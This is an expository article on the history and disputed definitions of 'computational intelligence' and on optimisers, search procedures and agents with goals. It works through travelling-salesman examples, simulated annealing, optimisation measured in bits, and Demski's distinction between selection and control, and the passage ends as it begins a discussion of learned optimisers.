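# Computational Intelligence: Optimisers, Search Procedures and Agents with Goals

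## What "computational intelligence" means

Computational intelligence is a loose name for a family of computing methods, most of them inspired by nature. Neural networks learn from data by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it through selection, recombination and mutation. Fuzzy systems reason with statements that can be partly true, such as "the room is warm". Engineers use these methods to recognise patterns, control machines and tackle problems too messy for exact mathematics. Some authors use the name for artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole.

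Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and programs now outdo people at many other tasks. Newcomers to the subject often ask whether a program that beats every human at a task is intelligent, and whether it wants anything. The name "computational intelligence" doesn't answer these questions, because the field's founders adopted it partly for practical reasons and never settled on a definition. It is applied to systems ranging from routines that minimise a number to robots that run errands.

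### How the field got its name

The methods of computational intelligence are older than the name. In a 2016 article on the term's history in IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine, James Bezdek, an applied mathematician who helped to spread the term, dated neural networks to 1943, evolutionary computation to 1954 and fuzzy sets to 1965. Nick Cercone and Gordon McCalla, who apparently coined "computational intelligence", made it the title of a Canadian research journal in 1985. One reason they gave in the first issue was that the name seemed "short enough to be catchy". Bezdek admired their candour and thought catchiness explained much of the term's later success, since funders and journal editors grow tired of old buzzwords.

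Bezdek wrote the first definition in a 1992 paper on neural networks and pattern recognition, partly to make his field's language more restrained. He complained of "seductive semantics", the use of words like "neural", "adaptive" and "cognitive", whose everyday meanings suggest far more about an algorithm than the theory or experiments support. He proposed three levels of system instead. A computational system takes in sensor data and does arithmetic on it. An artificial system adds "knowledge tidbits", the symbolic knowledge that people supply. A biological system is an organism, with a brain for hardware and a mind for software. Each level contains the one below it, so Bezdek considered computational intelligence a subset of AI, at the lowest level of the scheme.

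Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994), in their introduction to *Computational Intelligence: Imitating Life*, quoted the strict version of the definition, in which a computationally intelligent system depends on numerical data and does not rely on "knowledge". Bezdek's more detailed version, from the same year, requires the system to deal only with low-level numerical data, have a pattern-recognition component, and use no knowledge in the AI sense. It must also begin to show adaptivity, fault tolerance, speed approaching that of people, and error rates close to theirs.

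Nothing on that list requires a system to want anything. A camera system that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones meets every criterion if it adjusts to changing light, keeps working when a few pixels fail, and matches a human sorter for speed and accuracy. Bezdek would have accepted this, since his *What is computational intelligence?* had the modest aim of steering readers towards "rational expectations" about models that mimic human intelligence.

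The term spread because the IEEE Neural Networks Council needed a new name. The IEEE had set up the council in 1990 to cover only neural networks, but in July 1991 the council extended its remit to genetic algorithms, evolutionary programming and fuzzy systems. Robert Marks, its first president, reprints the emails about the new name in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots* (Marks, 2010). In March 1992 the council's committee voted for "Intelligent Systems Council", which a higher IEEE board eventually rejected. Nobody much liked that name anyway, because AI researchers already used it for something else. On 9 April Bezdek suggested "Computational Intelligence Council", and Russell Eberhart, the president at the time, backed him the same evening. Eberhart found the phrase more descriptive than "intelligent systems", and thought "intelligent" and "systems" were both overworked. Three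 days later Marks proposed it as the name for the large congress that the council was planning for 1994. In the emails, the correspondents compared names but did not propose a test for recognising a computationally intelligent system.

That congress met in Orlando in the summer of 1994. IEEE's call for papers announced conferences on neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation under a single title, and according to Zurada and colleagues nobody had brought the three together in one place before. The council later became the IEEE Neural Networks Society, and then the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, in 2003 by Marks's account and in 2004 according to IEEE's *Computational Intelligence Society* page.

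Shared critics helped hold the three groups together. In 1993 a writer in an IEEE control engineering magazine dismissed the enthusiasm for fuzzy logic and neural networks as "pure unsupported claptrap", and E. M. Mamdani, a pioneer of fuzzy control, replied that control engineers suffered from a "cult of analyticity". Walter Karplus, president of the council in 1996, said that the field "substitutes intensive computation for insight into how the system works", a description of the groups' common ground that Bezdek later quoted.

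Marks gives an example from the same year of what that could mean in practice. The internal affairs department of the Chicago police used a neural network to predict which of the city's 12,500 officers would lose their jobs or resign under investigation, as nearly 200 of their colleagues had. The network flagged 91. The police union objected, and a ruling barred the department from using the results because they came with no explanation.

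### The attempt to separate the field from AI by counting papers

Bezdek treated computational intelligence as a part of AI. Zurada and colleagues partly disagreed. They accepted that neural networks are artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense of the words, but denied that they belonged to the established research community called "Artificial Intelligence", with capital letters. Their evidence was publication counts from two database searches in July 1993. One search covered works entered since 1989 in INSPEC, which indexes more than 4,000 journals in physics, electrical engineering and computing, and the other covered US patents.

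| Search category | INSPEC entries since 1989 | US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Computational intelligence | 21,307 | 384 |
| – neural networks | 16,574 | 262 |
| – fuzzy systems | 4,811 | 109 |
| Artificial intelligence | 28,166 | 266 |
| – expert systems | 15,575 | 131 |

In 1991 alone, computational intelligence had 7,050 entries and AI had 6,540. Only 14% of the AI entries also counted as computational intelligence, and Zurada and colleagues took this low overlap as confirmation that the two fields were distinct. The overlap was larger among patents, a third of which fell into both categories.

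The problem is that the researchers drew the boundary between the two fields when they chose their search terms, before they counted anything. For AI they searched for "artificial intelligence", "expert system", "machine intelligence" and "intelligent system". For computational intelligence they searched for neural networks, "fuzzy", "genetic algorithm", "evolutionary programming" and "artificial life". One topic also dominated each category. More than half of the AI entries concerned expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, and nearly four fifths of the computational intelligence entries concerned neural networks. Excluding papers on neural networks, fuzzy methods or both leaves only about 500 entries for evolutionary methods and artificial life together.

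So the figures mostly compare papers about neural networks with papers about expert systems. They are decent evidence that two groups of authors were using different vocabularies around 1990, but keyword counts could not settle whether their programs differed in kind. The boundary has not lasted, since neural networks have become the main method of AI.

### Rival definitions

Bezdek reports that Eberhart took a different view from 1995, arguing that adaptation is what computationally intelligent systems do and that it was hardly a stretch to say "computational intelligence and adaptation are synonymous". David Fogel, a specialist in evolutionary computation, criticised Bezdek's definition on similar grounds, arguing that any definition that uses the word "intelligence" has to deal with adaptation, and evolutionary adaptation in particular. Both proposals suit evolutionary algorithms well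 but fuzzy systems less well, because a fuzzy controller with a fixed set of rules does not learn. Fuzzy systems were one of the three methods that the council had built its identity on.

In their textbook *Computational Intelligence*, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998) used the term differently again, to mean the field that most people call AI. They preferred "computational" because "artificial" suggests "fake". An artificial pearl is fake, whereas a synthetic pearl is a real pearl that did not come from an oyster. They wanted to understand and build real intelligence.

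The opening chapter, *Computational Intelligence and Knowledge*, defines the field as the study of how to design intelligent agents. An agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a worm, a dog, a thermostat, an airplane, a person or a society. An intelligent agent must also act in ways that suit its circumstances and its goal, adapt when either changes, learn from experience, and choose sensibly given what it can perceive and compute.

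This conflicts with Bezdek's definition, which rules out knowledge. A major thesis of Poole and colleagues' book is that the field is the study of knowledge, and they worked mainly in formal logic, with neural networks as one alternative approach. One of their three running examples is a diagnostic assistant that reasons from facts about diseases or faulty wiring. It is close to a model case of computational intelligence for them, but falls outside the field by Bezdek's strict definition.

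Poole and colleagues draw the agent as a black box that takes in prior knowledge, past experience, observations, and goals or values, and produces actions. Including goals in the description is sensible when designing a machine, because the designer decides what it is for. But the description gives no method for finding out whether a machine that somebody else has built pursues a goal of its own. The thermostat illustrates this difficulty. They list it as an agent and a few pages later place it at the simple end of a range of "intelligent systems", although an ordinary thermostat does not learn and so fails one of their own conditions for intelligence.

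By 2009 Bart Craenen and A. E. Eiben, reviewing these efforts for an encyclopedia, had concluded that there was no commonly accepted definition. They sorted the attempts into discussions of key notions (such as Eberhart's adaptation), comparisons with AI, and lists of the areas that belong to the field. They found that some researchers saw computational intelligence as an alternative to AI, some saw it as part of AI, and others thought it was larger than AI. Bezdek quotes them at length and recommends their chapter.

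In *AI by Any Other Name*, a column he wrote as the society's president, Keller (2022) reported that members had tried a few years earlier to define the boundary between the two fields but reached no consensus. Keller once thought the division was clean, with symbols and logic on one side and numbers on the other. He changed his mind after reading the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", because it already included neural networks. VU Amsterdam's course page for *Computational Intelligence* likewise describes the term as having no agreed meaning yet.

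The official scope of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society has barely changed since 1991, when the council adopted almost exactly the current wording. The society's *Mission Statement* lists "biologically and linguistically motivated computational paradigms", followed by neural networks, connectionist systems, genetic algorithms, evolutionary programming, fuzzy systems and hybrids of these. The field's boundaries have become less clear, however. IEEE's *Computational intelligence* page now calls the field a branch of AI, which was Bezdek's position but not that of Zurada and colleagues, and the society publishes *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*. IJCNN's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society (CIS)* page gives a broader mission of advancing computational intelligence for the benefit of humanity and the natural world, and names no methods.

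In 2016, Bezdek concluded that the argument over "CI or AI" had become largely moot. He compared the term to "mathematics" or "physics", a heading over many specialities. A stranger who hears that someone is a professor of English has a fair idea of what that person does, but Bezdek doubted that "35 years in computational intelligence" would mean much to the same stranger.

### One label for very different systems

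The drawback matters for anyone who wants to know what a system is doing. The 1994 volume already covered a wide range. One contributor used genetic algorithms to schedule games and lay out fibre-optic networks. Others described an autonomous underwater vehicle whose neural controller adjusted itself to its surroundings. The scheduling program stops once it has produced a timetable, whereas the vehicle has to keep responding to the water around it. Both count as computational intelligence, and so does the Chicago network, which neither searched for a plan nor steered anything.

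The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, so they fall under the label too. They fit Bezdek's strict definition in that they compute with numbers and need no hand-written rules. But those numbers encode enormous amounts of text in which people wrote down what they know, so it is hard to say that the models use no knowledge. The label also doesn't indicate how people use a model. The same network can answer a single question and stop, or work for hours with software tools, checking results and choosing its next step.

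We therefore cannot tell from a superhuman score and the label "computational intelligence" whether a system only calculates answers to one kind of problem or pursues aims. A few more exact terms make this distinction clearer, and the example of a delivery firm is enough to introduce them.

### Basic vocabulary: planning a round and running a business

Suppose a driver has ten parcels to deliver from one depot, and a program has to choose the order of the stops. The *search space* is the set of candidate solutions that the program can consider. Here it contains every possible order, which makes 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800 candidates. The *objective function* is the rule that gives each candidate a score. For the delivery round it could be the total distance:

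f(x) = d(depot, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(x₁₀, depot)

In this formula, x is one order of the stops, x₁ is the first stop in that order, and d is the road distance between two points. A *search procedure* is a method for deciding which candidate to try next and when to stop. An *optimiser* is a system that looks for candidates with a high score or, as here, a low one.

A good optimiser may well find a shorter route than any human dispatcher could. It then prints the list of stops and halts. It will never output a plan to hire a second van, even if that would help, because it can only output orderings of the ten stops.

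Finding a path is one of eight things that Poole and colleagues say a robot must be able to do to carry packages and coffee around an office building. The robot also has to know where people's offices are, fit several errands into a limited carrying capacity, weigh uncertain outcomes, learn how its actions turn out, and avoid bumping into people.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The driver's policy might be to try the neighbour if nobody answers the door, and to take the parcel back to the depot if the neighbour is out too. The planner's list describes only one course of action, while a policy also covers situations that may never come up on a given day. A policy can be a page of instructions or a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs an action.

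Poole and colleagues use *agent* broadly to mean a system that acts in an environment. A program that dispatches the vans, answers customers and pays the invoices is an agent, and so is the thermostat in the depot. Because the term is so broad, calling something an agent does not imply that it has a goal in any demanding sense.

A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour serves to bring about, even when circumstances change. The owner of the delivery firm wants it to deliver its parcels and stay solvent. If a bridge closes, she sends the vans another way; if a van breaks down, she rents one; if a large customer leaves, she looks for a replacement. These actions have little in common except the outcome they serve, and an observer who knew that outcome could have roughly predicted them. The route planner, by contrast, will keep printing routes across the closed bridge until somebody corrects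 its map.

An objective function can differ from a goal, though the two are easily confused because both seem to describe what a system is for. Suppose the delivery firm's shortest round reaches the bakery an hour after closing time. The planner still ranks that round first, because f(x) includes distances but not opening hours. The owner would reject it, because she wants the flour to arrive while someone is there to take it in.

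## How a search procedure finds good solutions

The delivery firm's planner could measure all 3,628,800 orders of its ten stops and keep the shortest. No computer could do that for a few dozen stops, so the program has to find a good order by looking at only a tiny part of the search space. In most methods for doing this, the programmer supplies an objective function and a way of writing down candidates. The program then repeatedly proposes a candidate, scores it, and keeps or discards it. It stops and outputs one candidate when it runs out of time, when no proposal improves on what it has, or when it has proved that nothing better exists.

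### Five towns by hand

Suppose a van starts in town A, visits B, C, D and E once each, and returns to A. This is a small case of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip through a list of places, given the cost of travel between each pair. A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a rectangle, and E lies inside it, slightly nearer to B and C. The driving times in minutes are:

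| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | – | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 8 | – | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 6 | – | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | – |

The van can visit the other four towns in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Each trip takes equally long in either direction, which leaves 12 distinct tours:

| Tour (each returns to A) | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A-B-E-C-D | 30 |
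| A-B-C-D-E | 32 |
| A-E-B-C-D, A-B-C-E-D, A-B-E-D-C, A-B-D-C-E | 33 each |
| A-B-D-E-C, A-C-D-B-E, A-D-B-C-E, A-C-B-E-D | 37 each |
| A-C-E-B-D | 38 |
| A-C-B-D-E | 40 |

A local search works without this second table. It holds one tour at a time and tries small changes to it. The usual change is a swap: remove two roads that don't share a town, then join the two loose pieces the other way round. A five-town tour allows exactly five such swaps. The simplest local search, hill climbing, scores all five, makes the best one, and repeats until no swap helps. (Here the program is really climbing down, since short tours are good.)

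If the search starts on the worst tour, A-C-B-D-E, which takes 40 minutes, its best swap replaces the rectangle's diagonals, A–C and B–D, with A–B and C–D. The diagonals take 10 minutes each and the new roads take 6 each, so the swap saves 8 minutes, while each of the other four swaps saves only 3. The search therefore moves to A-B-C-D-E, which takes 32 minutes. From there, four of the five swaps lead to 33-minute tours and the fifth leads back to the 40-minute one, so the search stops and returns the 32-minute tour, although a 30-minute tour exists. To reach it, the program would have to change three roads at once, dropping B–C, D–E and E–A and adding B–E, E–C and A–D.

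Poole and Mackworth, who co-wrote the 1998 textbook, call such a dead end a local optimum in *Local Search for Optimization*, a section of their later textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*. A local optimum is at least as good as every candidate one step away from it, while a global optimum is at least as good as every other candidate. Whether a tour is a local optimum depends on which steps the program may take, and a search that could change three roads at a time would not have stopped at 32.

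Restarting the search from a different tour is a remedy that takes little computation. Ten of the 12 possible starting tours lead this search to the 30-minute tour, so two random starts would both miss it only once in 36 tries. But the search stops at the 30-minute tour for the same reason it stops at the 32-minute one, which is that none of the five swaps it tries shortens the tour, so the programmer can't tell from the result which kind of optimum the program has found.

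### Getting out of a dead end

Another remedy is to let the program accept worse solutions for a while. If it always took the best available swap, even a harmful one, it would go from 32 to 33 and then to 30. On larger problems it might keep returning to the same solutions, so a variant called tabu search bars it from undoing its most recent changes.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) adapted a different approach from physics in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*. Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and cooling it slowly, so that its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. In simulated annealing, the program picks a swap at random. If the swap doesn't lengthen the tour, the program accepts it. If the swap lengthens the tour by d minutes, the program accepts it with probability exp(−d/T), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and T is the "temperature",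 a number the program gradually lowers.

The rule helps with the five towns because a random swap usually adds 1 minute to the 32-minute tour but 3 minutes to the 30-minute tour.

| Probability of accepting the swap | T = 1 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| From 32 minutes to 33 (d = 1) | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| From 30 minutes to 33 (d = 3) | 0.05 | 0.000006 |

At the higher temperature, the search moves around fairly freely. At the lower one, it still leaves the dead end about once in 70 steps, but it leaves the best tour only about once in 200,000. It may need several attempts to escape the dead end, because from a 33-minute tour it is as likely to return to 32 as to go on to 30. Poole and Mackworth's *Local Search Variants* calls finding a good cooling schedule "an art". Its example schedule starts at T = 10 and multiplies T by 0.99 after each step, which brings T down to 0.07 after 500 steps.

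Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked on the physical design of computers, which involves placing components and routing wires between them. They tried the method on travelling salesman problems with up to several thousand cities. They described the method as a heuristic, a procedure that tends to find good solutions without guaranteeing the best.

In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm scores its whole population, removes some of the weaker members and replaces them with offspring made by recombining and slightly mutating the survivors. Recombination can find improvements that a single swap cannot. For example, two of the 33-minute tours, A-E-B-C-D and A-B-C-E-D, can produce the 30-minute tour if the child takes B–E and C–D from the first, A–B and C–E from the second, and A–D, which they share. The same parents can also produce the 32-minute tour or copies of themselves, so the algorithm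 relies on selection to favour the best offspring.

This approach holds the record on a much larger problem, a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata took a population of tours that his evolutionary algorithm had produced, added the previous record tour, which another program had found in 2021, and let the algorithm continue. In October 2025 it found a tour about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the old record.

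None of these heuristics is best for every problem. Poole and Mackworth treat the choice between slow, careful steps and quick, careless ones as an empirical question, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no procedure beats all others when averaged over every possible problem.

### Following a slope

Tours differ by whole roads, and there is nothing halfway between one order of stops and another. Many other problems have candidates that vary smoothly. Suppose the delivery firm wants to place a depot along a straight road, and the cost of a site x kilometres from the start is h(x) = (x − 3)². The best site is obviously at 3, but a program can find it by following the slope, and the same method works when nobody can see the answer in advance. This is gradient descent:

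new x = x − η × (slope of h at x)

Here η, the step size, is a small positive number that the programmer chooses. The slope of this h is 2(x − 3). Starting at x = 8 with η = 0.1, the slope is 10, so the program moves 1 kilometre back, to 7. The slope there is 8, so the next step takes it to 6.2. The step after that takes it to 5.56, and the steps keep getting smaller as the ground flattens out near 3. With η = 1.1, the first step overshoots to −3, the second goes back to 10.2, and each step lands further from 3 than the last.

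With many variables, the program does the same for each of them at once, which is how engineers adjust the connection strengths in a neural network. Gradient descent can get stuck too, because if h has several valleys, a small step size brings the program to the bottom of whichever valley it started in.

### Proving that nothing better exists

To be certain it has the shortest tour, a program has to rule out all the others, but it doesn't have to check them one by one. Branch and bound splits the candidates into groups and calculates a lower bound on the length of the tours in each group. If a group's lower bound is at least as long as the shortest tour found so far, the program discards the whole group.

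A crude lower bound is enough for the five towns. Every tour uses two roads at each town, and each road joins two towns, so a tour takes at least half the total time of the two shortest roads at every town. That total is 12 + 11 + 11 + 12 + 10 = 56 minutes, so no tour takes less than 28. The current tour takes 30 minutes, so it is at most 2 minutes longer than the best possible tour.

Now split the tours by whether they use the road A–D. If a tour does, then A and D each have to spend 8 minutes on one of their two roads, and the same calculation gives a bound of 30. If it doesn't, there are two possibilities:

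- The tour links E to both A and D. E then has no road to spare for B or C, which have to use the 8-minute road between them. The bound is 32.
- The tour leaves out A–E or D–E. If it leaves out A–E, A has only the roads to B and C left, and the bound is again 32. The rectangle is symmetrical, so leaving out D–E gives the same result.

Every tour belongs to one of these groups, and no group has a lower bound under 30 minutes, so the 30-minute tour is optimal. Proving this did not require calculating the lengths of the other 11 tours.

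A tour may be closer to optimal than anyone has proved. For the world tour, the best lower bound dates from 2007 and is 0.0471% below the length of the record tour. A tour up to about 3,500 kilometres shorter could therefore exist, but nobody has shown whether one does.

### The shortest walk to 81,998 bars

In 2025 William Cook, Daniel Espinoza, Marcos Goycoolea and Keld Helsgaun found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order of stops would be faster, given the walking times they used. The tour takes 15,386,177 seconds, or a little over 178 days of nonstop walking. Their results appear in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

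There was one such time for each of the 81,998 × 81,997 / 2 = 3,361,795,003 pairs of bars. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Cook likes to contrast such results with the Washington Post's statement that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. That is about right for a program that measures every tour in turn at 800 million a second. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* recounts that a desktop computer using better methods found an optimal walk over 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds.

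The team found the tour with LKH, a program Helsgaun wrote, and used another program to prove it optimal. LKH is a local search like the one on the five towns, but it takes much larger steps. In *General k-opt submoves for the Lin–Kernighan TSP heuristic*, Helsgaun (2009) tested a version on problems of up to ten million cities and found that its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of cities. There are far too many ways to swap five links at a time for the program to try them all. According to a description of an earlier version at DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, LKH considers only a short list of promising links, which it draws from minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks that connect every stop.

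The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* includes a diary of the search. Cook sent Helsgaun the data on 10 December 2024. An hour later Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, already within 0.1% of the best possible. The next day he merged 47 LKH tours and got one of 15,386,177 seconds. By 14 December three independent runs had produced tours of exactly that length. The team was confident that this was very close to optimal, since the same thing had happened with a Japanese problem a month before. However, three runs that agree could all be stuck in the same way.

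The proof took about three months, using a program called Concorde. Concorde gets its bounds from linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total subject to simple arithmetical rules. It gives each link between two bars a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link and 0 that it doesn't. Fractions are allowed, so two links from the same bar can each have a value of 0.5. The first rule is that the values of the links at every bar add up to two, for one link in and one link out. This alone would allow separate loops, say one around Seoul and another around Busan, so a second rule requires the values of the links leaving any group of bars to add up to at least two.

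Every real tour obeys these rules, so the smallest total that any assignment of values can give is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. Concorde then looks for another rule that every tour obeys but the current fractional answer breaks, adds it, and solves the problem again. Each new rule (a "cutting plane") removes some fractional answers and tends to raise the bound. When progress slows, the program branches as in the five-town example, for instance by considering tours that use a certain link separately from those that don't. The team gave Concorde a starting limit on tour length of 15,386,178 seconds, one more than Helsgaun's tour, so that the search would have to find an optimal tour itself.

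The branching stage for the Korean problem took only 2,121 subproblems. The team's 2021 record, for 57,912 Dutch monuments, had needed 386,025. The whole Korean computation would have taken a single processor core about 44 years, against 97 for the Dutch one, but the university's servers split the work among many cores. For the Korean problem, the team had Concorde test 16 ways of splitting the candidates before each branch, which is slow but tends to keep the search small. Cook said he didn't know whether the new strategy explained the smaller search or the team had just been lucky with this problem, since running it enough times to find out would have taken too much computation.

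It is the largest road-map problem anyone has solved to proven optimality. The largest of any kind is slightly bigger, a tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. Concorde solved it in 2005–06, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. In 1954, the record was 49 cities, according to the university's list of past records.

### What the programs lacked

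The search programs used a very limited representation of South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data* describes a 22-gigabyte file of walking times between numbered points. A separate routing program had calculated these times before the search began, using bar locations from a police database. The search produced an ordering of the numbers from 1 to 81,998. Nothing in the search represented a bar, a street or a person. Concorde had handled the points on a chip by the same general method, and it would have treated the Korean numbers the same way if they had been drilling times for a circuit board.

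The two programs also did not act on anything outside the computer. If a bar had closed in January 2025, the computation would have continued with the old list. The answer was of no use to the programs, only to Cook's team, who use large travelling salesman problems to develop and test general-purpose optimisation methods.

LKH will look for a short tour whatever table of times it receives, but each new table is a new problem that somebody has to supply, so this doesn't show that LKH pursues an outcome across changed circumstances. When there were obstacles to solving a given problem, people did the adapting. On small problems, Cook can start Concorde with its default settings and wait. On the largest ones, his team watches the gap between the lower bound and the best tour, switches between cutting planes and branching, and tries out new routines while the computation is running. The persistence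 and changes of plan that an observer might take for a sign of purpose came largely from the mathematicians.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, proposed a way to put a number on how strongly a process has optimised. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) the number depends on how small a target the process has hit. Count the candidates at least as good as the one it found, divide by the number of all candidates, and take the logarithm:

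optimisation in bits = −log₂(candidates at least as good / all candidates)

Each additional bit means that half as many solutions are at least as good. The best of the 12 five-town tours scores −log₂(1/12), or about 3.6 bits. The 32-minute tour, where hill climbing got stuck, is one of the best two and scores 2.6 bits. A 33-minute tour is in the best half and scores 1 bit, and the worst tour scores 0.

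For South Korea there are 81,997!/2 possible tours, where 81,997! is the product of all the whole numbers up to 81,997. If exactly one of them is the shortest, the score is log₂(81,997!/2), or about 1.22 million bits. Concorde's proof shows that no tour is shorter than this one, but not how many are equally short. Even a million equally short tours would lower the score by only about 20 bits.

By this measure, two programs with no senses, actions or stake in the result did an enormous amount of optimisation. Strong optimisation therefore doesn't require an agent with goals, or even an agent in Poole and colleagues' broad sense. There is more reason to doubt the size of the number, however.

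The formula compares the result with a tour drawn at random, although people don't plan walks that way. Yudkowsky said explicitly that the measure depends on a prior assumption about what would happen without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several measures, includes this assumption in the formula as a "default distribution", the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimiser does nothing or takes some default action. Changing the default can change the score drastically. Hill climbing from a random start finds the best five-town tour in ten cases out of 12. If that is the default, the same 30-minute tour scores log₂(12/10), or about 0.26 bits, instead of 3.6. For South Korea, running LKH and merging the results gave the optimal length in all three of Helsgaun's independent runs. With that as the default, the score falls from 1.22 million bits to almost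 zero.

A commenter on the 2023 review argued that choosing the default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default should give the taco a lower probability in the desert. But anyone who can work out those probabilities already has most of an explanation of why some tasks are harder than others, which the measure was supposed to provide.

Even with the default fixed, the measure has a further weakness, which is that it ignores difficulty. Sorting 81,998 different numbers into ascending order picks out the one correct arrangement from 81,998! possibilities. Measured against a random shuffle, this scores about 17 bits more than the Korean tour, yet a laptop can do it in a fraction of a second. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post complained that the formula ignores the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem.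 Another had compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks, which seems to take a more powerful optimiser even when the target is equally small. Yudkowsky replied that this comparison was about the effort a search takes, which he wasn't trying to measure, and that a problem that is easy for one kind of mind can defeat another. The bits measure how rare the result is among the alternatives and don't count the 44 years of processor time spent on the tour.

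## Choosing among options and steering through feedback

A program that plans a tour can try bad tours without harm, because only the tour it finally prints matters. A thermostat can't test options this way, because overheating the room makes the people inside hot. But the thermostat, like the program, produces a result that would be unlikely without it.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimiser" for two different things. *Selection* means trying many candidates, scoring each and outputting one. *Control* means following a single course of events, sensing how it is going and correcting it on the way. A system that does this is a *controller*. Demski had no formal definition of either, so he worked from examples, mainly simulated annealing for selection and a heat-seeking missile for control, and looked for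 the feature that separates them.

### A thermostat and a heating timetable

Suppose a room is at 12 degrees and the target is 20. Every ten minutes a thermostat measures the temperature T and supplies enough heat to close half the gap. (Ordinary thermostats only switch the heater on and off, but this kind makes the arithmetic easier.)

new T = T + ½ × (20 − T)

The gap is 8 degrees at first, so the room warms by 4, to 16. It then goes to 18, 19 and 19.5.

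An optimiser could do the same job by planning the heating in advance. Suppose the heater can warm the room by at most 4 degrees per step. The optimiser searches all the heating timetables for the next hour, assuming that the room keeps its heat. Its objective function adds up the gaps between the room's temperature and 20 degrees after each of the six steps, and a lower total is better. The best timetable supplies 4 degrees, then 4 more, then nothing. Its total is 4, the lowest possible, because the first step can't take the room past 16 degrees. The thermostat's total is about 7.9, so the timetable does better if nothing goes wrong.

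Now somebody briefly opens a window after the third step, and the room loses 6 degrees.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Window | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 12 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| Timetable | 12 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The thermostat's total rises to 13.1 and the timetable's to 22. The timetable was perfect for the optimiser's model of the room, but it does not adjust to the real room's temperature.

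Feedback doesn't always bring a system to its target. If the window stays open and the room loses 2 degrees at every step, the room settles at 16 degrees, where correcting half the gap only replaces the 2 degrees lost. Engineers fix this by making the controller add up past gaps and supply extra heat in proportion to the total. A controller can also correct too strongly. With a powerful heater and cooler, correcting by 2.2 times the gap would send the room from 12 degrees to 29.6, then down to 8.5, with the error growing at each step.

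Gradient descent overshoots in the same way when its step size is too large, because it can follow the same formula as the thermostat. On h(T) = (T − 20)² with a step size of 0.25, it produces the same values as the thermostat: 12, 16, 18 and 19. A computer can calculate these in a fraction of a second and print only the last, so the earlier values don't matter, but people in the room have to sit through every temperature. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is selecting or controlling.

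### What separates selection from control

One possible dividing line is whether a system can try options and discard them. A route planner can return to any tour it has seen, but the thermostat cannot go back and heat the same afternoon differently. This matters for measuring optimisation in bits, because all 12 tours of the five towns can be counted. The alternatives to a heated afternoon are the temperatures the room would have had under some other arrangement, and someone has to choose that arrangement. Choosing a baseline is already awkward for tours, and it is harder for the thermostat.

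Demski considered defining the distinction by how hard it is to score an option. If scoring is easy enough, a program can check every option. As scoring gets harder, the program can try fewer options and has to choose them more carefully. If it can't try any, it must commit to one option and try to make it a good one, which is control. But he found exceptions in both directions. Chess programs search through moves although they can't score a move exactly, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. It doesn't need trial and error, because the reading already determines how much heat to supply.

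Another possible criterion is whether early choices change later ones. A tour is equally long whether the program tries it first or last, but a chess move changes which moves are possible next. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown odds is a difficult case for this criterion, because playing one machine doesn't change the odds on any of them. Demski still counted this as control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every play and has to weigh learning about an unfamiliar machine against using the best one so far.

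That suggests asking whether only the final output counts. Demski thought this was the best definition he had. A company can let a neural network perform terribly for millions of training steps in the laboratory if it works in the end. It would hesitate to run the same training on a live website, where performance might drop sharply before it improved.

Demski's own counterexample was natural selection. It seemed to him an obvious case of selection, yet it has no final output, and every generation has to survive. A commenter questioned whether it was selection, since it can only modify organisms that already exist, and how well an organism does depends on the others around it, which earlier rounds of selection produced. By the commenter's count, it met just one of Demski's four criteria, direct feedback on each candidate. The disagreement is hard to settle because the criteria usually occur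 together, and Demski never said which one should decide when only some are met.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski was responding to a paper on learned optimisers, which are trained systems that are themselves optimisers. The paper counted a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. This excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but was itself the result of its designers' search. Demski accepted that exclusion, but he worried that the definition also excluded much more powerful things, and he used five examples to show where.

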